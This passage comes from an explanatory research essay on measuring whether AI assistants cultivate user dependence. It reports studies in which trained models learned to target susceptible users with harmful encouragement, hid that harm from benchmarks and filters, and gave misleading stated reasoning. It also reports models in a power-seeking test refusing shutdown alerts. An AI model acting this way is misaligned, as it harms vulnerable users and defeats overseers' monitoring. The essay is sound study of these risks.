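The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called her plan clever and assured her that nobody would notice.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of reply. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users did, and the rest preferred sound advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

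The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. In another version, nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, so the model had to work out which kind of user it was talking to. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

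One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Many of the harmful models scored no worse than the original, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all.

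The other remedy used a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of it worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, a behavior the filter tended to miss. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that got through.

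*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of different sizes and a different training method. Half the users were susceptible. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and politics settings. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Once they described the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Larger models seem better at detecting both reasons for caution and a user's desire for approval.

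Testing the models before this training would not have revealed which ones would become harmful. Three sizes of Qwen1.5 treated susceptible users no worse than others before it, but behaved very differently afterwards. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined didn't predict the outcome either. A developer who trains a model on user ratings would therefore have to test it again afterwards.

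Neither study observed influence building up. Conversations in the original study lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and produced no clear increase in harmful behaviour. They describe their result as gaming users' feedback, because the model exploited users' existing weaknesses and did not change the users in a deeper or more lasting way.

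The advice setting comes closest to cultivation. If the model's first reply led a user to try the harmful activity, the user enjoyed it and could rate later replies more highly. The model could therefore gain from a change it had caused, but only within the same short conversation and only because the researchers had written that rule.

### Ten tasks on one computer

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Their SysAdmin test, in which language models act as computer administrators, gave models more time to build on what they had gained. In each run, a model did ten tasks on the same computer and in the same conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. A model that gave itself extra access during one task might be able to use it in the next.

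Seven models did ten runs in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. In one condition, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. In another, they said that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third condition included both messages, and the fourth included neither. A language model then looked for five signs of power-seeking: self-preservation, increased autonomy, unnecessary resources, unauthorised changes to the computer, and concealment.

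The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The reviewers found no missed cases in a sample of the unflagged tasks and assumed there were none in the rest. The researchers also explicitly told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge could detect blatant power-seeking, but not that it would detect subtler attempts.

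The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. Before correction, the rate was 1 per cent with only the threat and 2 per cent with neither message. But models often refused to stop when a security alert told them to abandon a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, even though the alert included the correct code. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately. A model might refuse such an order because it wanted to keep its position, but a cautious administrator might also refuse if they suspected a trick, and both models gave that suspicion as their reason.

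Going beyond the task isn't enough to show that a system seeks influence either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, partly because it could see the names of later tasks and started working on them before being asked. The researchers attributed much of this to confusion rather than strategy.

SysAdmin could have detected accumulation, but the published results don't show whether access gained in one task made it easier to gain more in the next. The tasks also always came in the same order, so any increase in power-seeking during a run might have happened because the later tasks were harder. Researchers could shuffle the tasks and compare how a model handles the same task when it comes second and when it comes ninth. Azarm and colleagues also suggest tasks that last days or weeks, which would give control more time to build up.

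### Measuring the effect on users

A fuller test would measure accumulation, durability and dependence in people, and test for influence-seeking separately. Each needs its own comparison:

| Criterion | Quantity | Comparison | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | How much a single recommendation changes users' choices, month by month | Users of an equally useful system | Mistaking trust earned by good advice for cultivated reliance |
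| Durability | How much of the change remains after a break | People who never used the system | Assuming that an effect will keep fading at its early rate |
| Dependence | What users can no longer do without the system, or how much they would need to be paid to give it up | The same users before they had it, and people who never had it | Counting the loss of a useful tool as a loss of skill |
| Influence-seeking | How much immediate usefulness the system gives up when lasting influence would benefit it | The same kinds of request from users who will not return | Mistaking good teaching for cultivation |

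To measure accumulation, researchers could ask people to choose between two equally good hotels and have the assistant recommend one at random. Suppose that 55 per cent of new users pick the recommended hotel, which is 5 points more than chance. After six months, 70 per cent do so, or 20 points more than chance. The assistant's influence has accumulated. But if the figure for an equally useful assistant rises from 55 to 68 per cent, being useful explains most of the growth, and only 2 points remain unexplained. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example and the next.)

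Researchers should match the two assistants on how well people do with their help, not on how highly people rate them. Reliance may raise ratings, so a comparison assistant with equally high ratings might encourage just as much reliance.

To measure durability, researchers could randomly choose when each person stops using the assistant, then follow everyone for several months. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the results of advice and planning may take days or weeks to appear. For example, a user who accepts bad pension advice may be satisfied with it that day.

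The withdrawal test would measure lost skill as described earlier for the teacher. It could also measure how unwilling people are to give up the assistant, by asking how much they would need to be paid to go another week without one. The researchers should then ask how much people would need to be paid to switch to an equally useful assistant. Someone who wants £40 to go without any assistant but only £2 to switch depends on having help, not on this particular system. Someone who wants £35 to switch may be attached to this one, or may have months of notes stored in it.

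### Testing the system for seeking

To find out whether a system seeks influence, researchers would have to change what it stands to gain and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Suppose researchers test a budgeting assistant under four conditions, sending it 1,000 requests in each, drawn at random from the same pool. They tell the assistant either that the user will keep coming back or that the user will close their account after this conversation. They also tell it whether it will keep notes on the conversation. The four conditions cover every combination of the two.

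The assistant should start with the same information about each user in every condition. Otherwise, memory could improve its answers simply by giving it more information. Accountants who don't know the condition then score each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it solves the user's problem that day. Half the users state a mistaken belief about their finances, to test whether the assistant just agrees with people. Some real users also use the assistant for eight weeks with memory on, then draw up a budget alone. Their average score on this task was 50 before the eight weeks began.

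Here are invented results for four assistants:

| Measure | Useful | Agreeable | Teaching | Influence-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time users, memory off | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| One-time users, memory on | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Returning users, memory off | 85 | 75 | 80 | 81 |
| Returning users, memory on | 85 | 75 | 72 | 70 |
| Points lost when the user is mistaken | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' own budgets after eight weeks | 55 | 50 | 70 | 45 |

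The useful assistant gives its best answer to everyone. People may come to rely on it heavily, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is trying to make them dependent.

The agreeable assistant does worse, but by the same amount in all four conditions. It scores 85 with users who are right and 65 with users who are wrong, because it doesn't correct them. People might enjoy this and become reliant, so it could do badly on the tests of its effects. But it is just as agreeable with users who will never return, so it probably isn't seeking lasting influence. The models in the study by Williams and colleagues might well show this pattern. They adapted to which users would reward harmful encouragement, but nothing in their training made it matter whether a user would come back another day.

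The influence-seeking assistant gives one-time users its best answers, so it is able to produce them. It holds something back from returning users, and its answers to them score 4 points lower without memory and 15 points lower with it. A drop without memory makes sense because users can form a habit even if the assistant forgets them. Memory might make holding back more worthwhile by letting the assistant choose what to leave out for each user.

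The teaching assistant shows almost the same drop. It gives returning users part of the answer and lets them work out the rest. But its users get much better at budgeting alone, while users of the influence-seeking assistant get worse. An improvement in skill doesn't settle every question about whether a change is acceptable, but it makes cultivation a much less likely explanation.

The researchers should also check whether giving partial answers increases reliance. They could give some returning users the full answers the assistant wrote for one-time users. If 45 per cent of this group came back within a week, compared with 60 per cent of those who received partial answers, holding back would be making the assistant less useful while increasing repeat visits.

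The researchers could then test whether the assistant stops giving returning users partial answers when lasting influence no longer increases its reward. For example, they could tell it that the user will return but that only today's rating counts. If its score with returning users rose from 70 to 85, it was probably holding back for the sake of later ratings. If the score stayed at 70, the assistant might value influence for its own sake, or it might have learned a simple rule to give returning users partial answers. The researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by signalling a return visit in an unfamiliar way, such as having the user mention a newly bought annual subscription. A rule tied to particular words probably wouldn't apply to the new signal.

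This test works only if the assistant understands and believes what it is told about ratings. Developers could also train two copies that differ only in whether later ratings count towards training, like the pair of recommenders suggested earlier. If only the copy trained on later ratings learned to hold back, those ratings must have caused the behaviour. Unlike the four conditions, which show how the finished system responds, this comparison would show what the training encourages.

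Because of the patience threshold in Oberman's model, the test should also vary how many visits the assistant can expect.

### Finding a few targeted users

If scores typically vary by about 20 points between conversations, 1,000 conversations per condition would measure the difference between two conditions to within about 1.8 points, so a 15-point drop would be unmistakable. But if the assistant held back only with the most susceptible 2 per cent of users, and their scores fell by 15 points, the average would fall by 0.3 points. The researchers would need about 34,000 conversations per condition to measure the difference to within 0.3 points.

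It would take less work to include many susceptible users and score them separately, but it is hard to know how the system identifies them. It could rely on a trait that nobody would think to test, such as whether a user prefers red or blue. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend checking conversations like those the model saw in training, which usually only the developer can do. An outside tester who wrote new conversations might leave out the detail that triggers the behaviour.

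### Would the test punish good tools?

People rely on good tools, so a test that penalised systems because people rely on them would favour worse systems. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) warns that it would be premature to treat dependency as inherently problematic. Researchers who study reliance also recognise that people can rely on a system too little.

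Comparing the system with an equally useful one answers much of this objection, because it subtracts the reliance that comes from usefulness. But there may be no equally useful system to compare with the best one available. The developer could compare it with a version of the same system trained only on independent ratings of single replies. That version would have little incentive to cultivate reliance, but it might also be less useful, which would make the comparison unfair again.

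The risk is greater if a company uses the test score in training, because a model could reduce reliance by giving worse advice until people left. It would be better to penalise a system for being less useful to returning users than it could be, unless this helps them learn more. This rule would not penalise a useful assistant, however much people relied on it.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the evidence that models learn to exploit users comes from tests in which language models played the users. *Long-term Measurements* warns that simulated people tend to become less realistic as a simulation gets longer, and that they can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data. Eshuijs and colleagues also found low agreement between the model that supplied their users' ratings and a second model that rated the same replies.

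Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful advice, since their model learned to target 2 per cent of users. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers. Those people were judging the models' work rather than seeking help with their lives, so the experiment supports the general mechanism better than it supports the therapy result.

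The objection matters less for testing whether an assistant seeks influence than for testing its effects on users. To find out whether an assistant behaves differently with returning users, researchers need users it treats as real, and simulated ones may be good enough. But measuring dependence requires people, because a simulated user can't lose a skill or a friend the way a person can.

### The cost of long trials

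Trials with people are slow, and people drop out. If attached users are more likely to stay, average attachment can rise even though nobody has become more attached. Suppose 50 people score 20 for attachment and 50 score 60, so the average is 40. If 40 of the low scorers leave, the average for the rest is 53. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying people to answer the final questions even if they stopped using the system months before. People may also behave differently because they know someone is recording their conversations.

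It would also be wrong to make people dependent just to see how hard it was for them to stop. Researchers could first test the system on simulated users, and run a long trial only if it showed no sign of holding back. They could exclude people in crisis, end the trial for anyone who reached a set level of distress, and ask for consent again during the trial, because people's views may change once they become attached. These precautions would leave out the people most likely to become dependent, so the trial would probably underestimate the worst effects.

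Outages and model retirements already interrupt AI services. Researchers who had tested users beforehand could use an interruption as a withdrawal test without cutting off access themselves. But an outage usually lasts only hours, which is long enough to show whether people can finish their work without the service but too short to show how long they would take to relearn how to do it.

### Influence spread across many people

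Suppose a shopping assistant makes each user 1 percentage point more likely to choose a certain supplier. If ten million users each make one purchase, the supplier gains 100,000 sales. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would measure the effect only to within about 4 points, so it would probably miss it. Repeating the withdrawal test on the same people wouldn't help, because each of them could easily stop using the assistant.

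Larger trials could detect the small change in each user's choices, but they might still miss later effects on the market. If the extra sales drove other suppliers out of business, everyone would have fewer choices, including people in the comparison group who had never used the assistant. Comparing the two groups would not reveal this loss, because it would affect both.

Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole towns to different assistants and comparing how many suppliers survived in each. Towns trade with one another, so some of the influence would still spread between them, and a trial with 20 towns is much less precise than one with 20,000 separate people. Researchers could also count how often the assistant recommends each supplier. If it names the same supplier to nearly everyone, it could be concentrating influence even if no single user has noticeably changed.

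### Systems that recognise a test

A system that seeks influence might give its best answers whenever it suspects it is being tested, so a good score would be weak evidence that it behaves the same way in ordinary use. Azarm and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making their computer realistic and by reading the models' stated thoughts for signs that they had recognised the test.

Stated thoughts may not reveal what drives a model, though. When Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private space to reason in before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Researchers who read only those thoughts might have concluded that the model was misguided but well-meaning, and missed that it gave the same user different advice when the notes described the user as independent.

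The four conditions don't rely on what a system says about its motives, but a message announcing that a user will never return might reveal to the system that it is being tested. A developer could avoid this by running part of the test on real users, where the system would have nothing artificial to notice. The developer could randomly turn memory on for some new users and off for others, as companies often do when trying out features, then have experts compare how completely the system answered similar questions. The developer would need users' permission to have people read conversations about their debts or their health, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.
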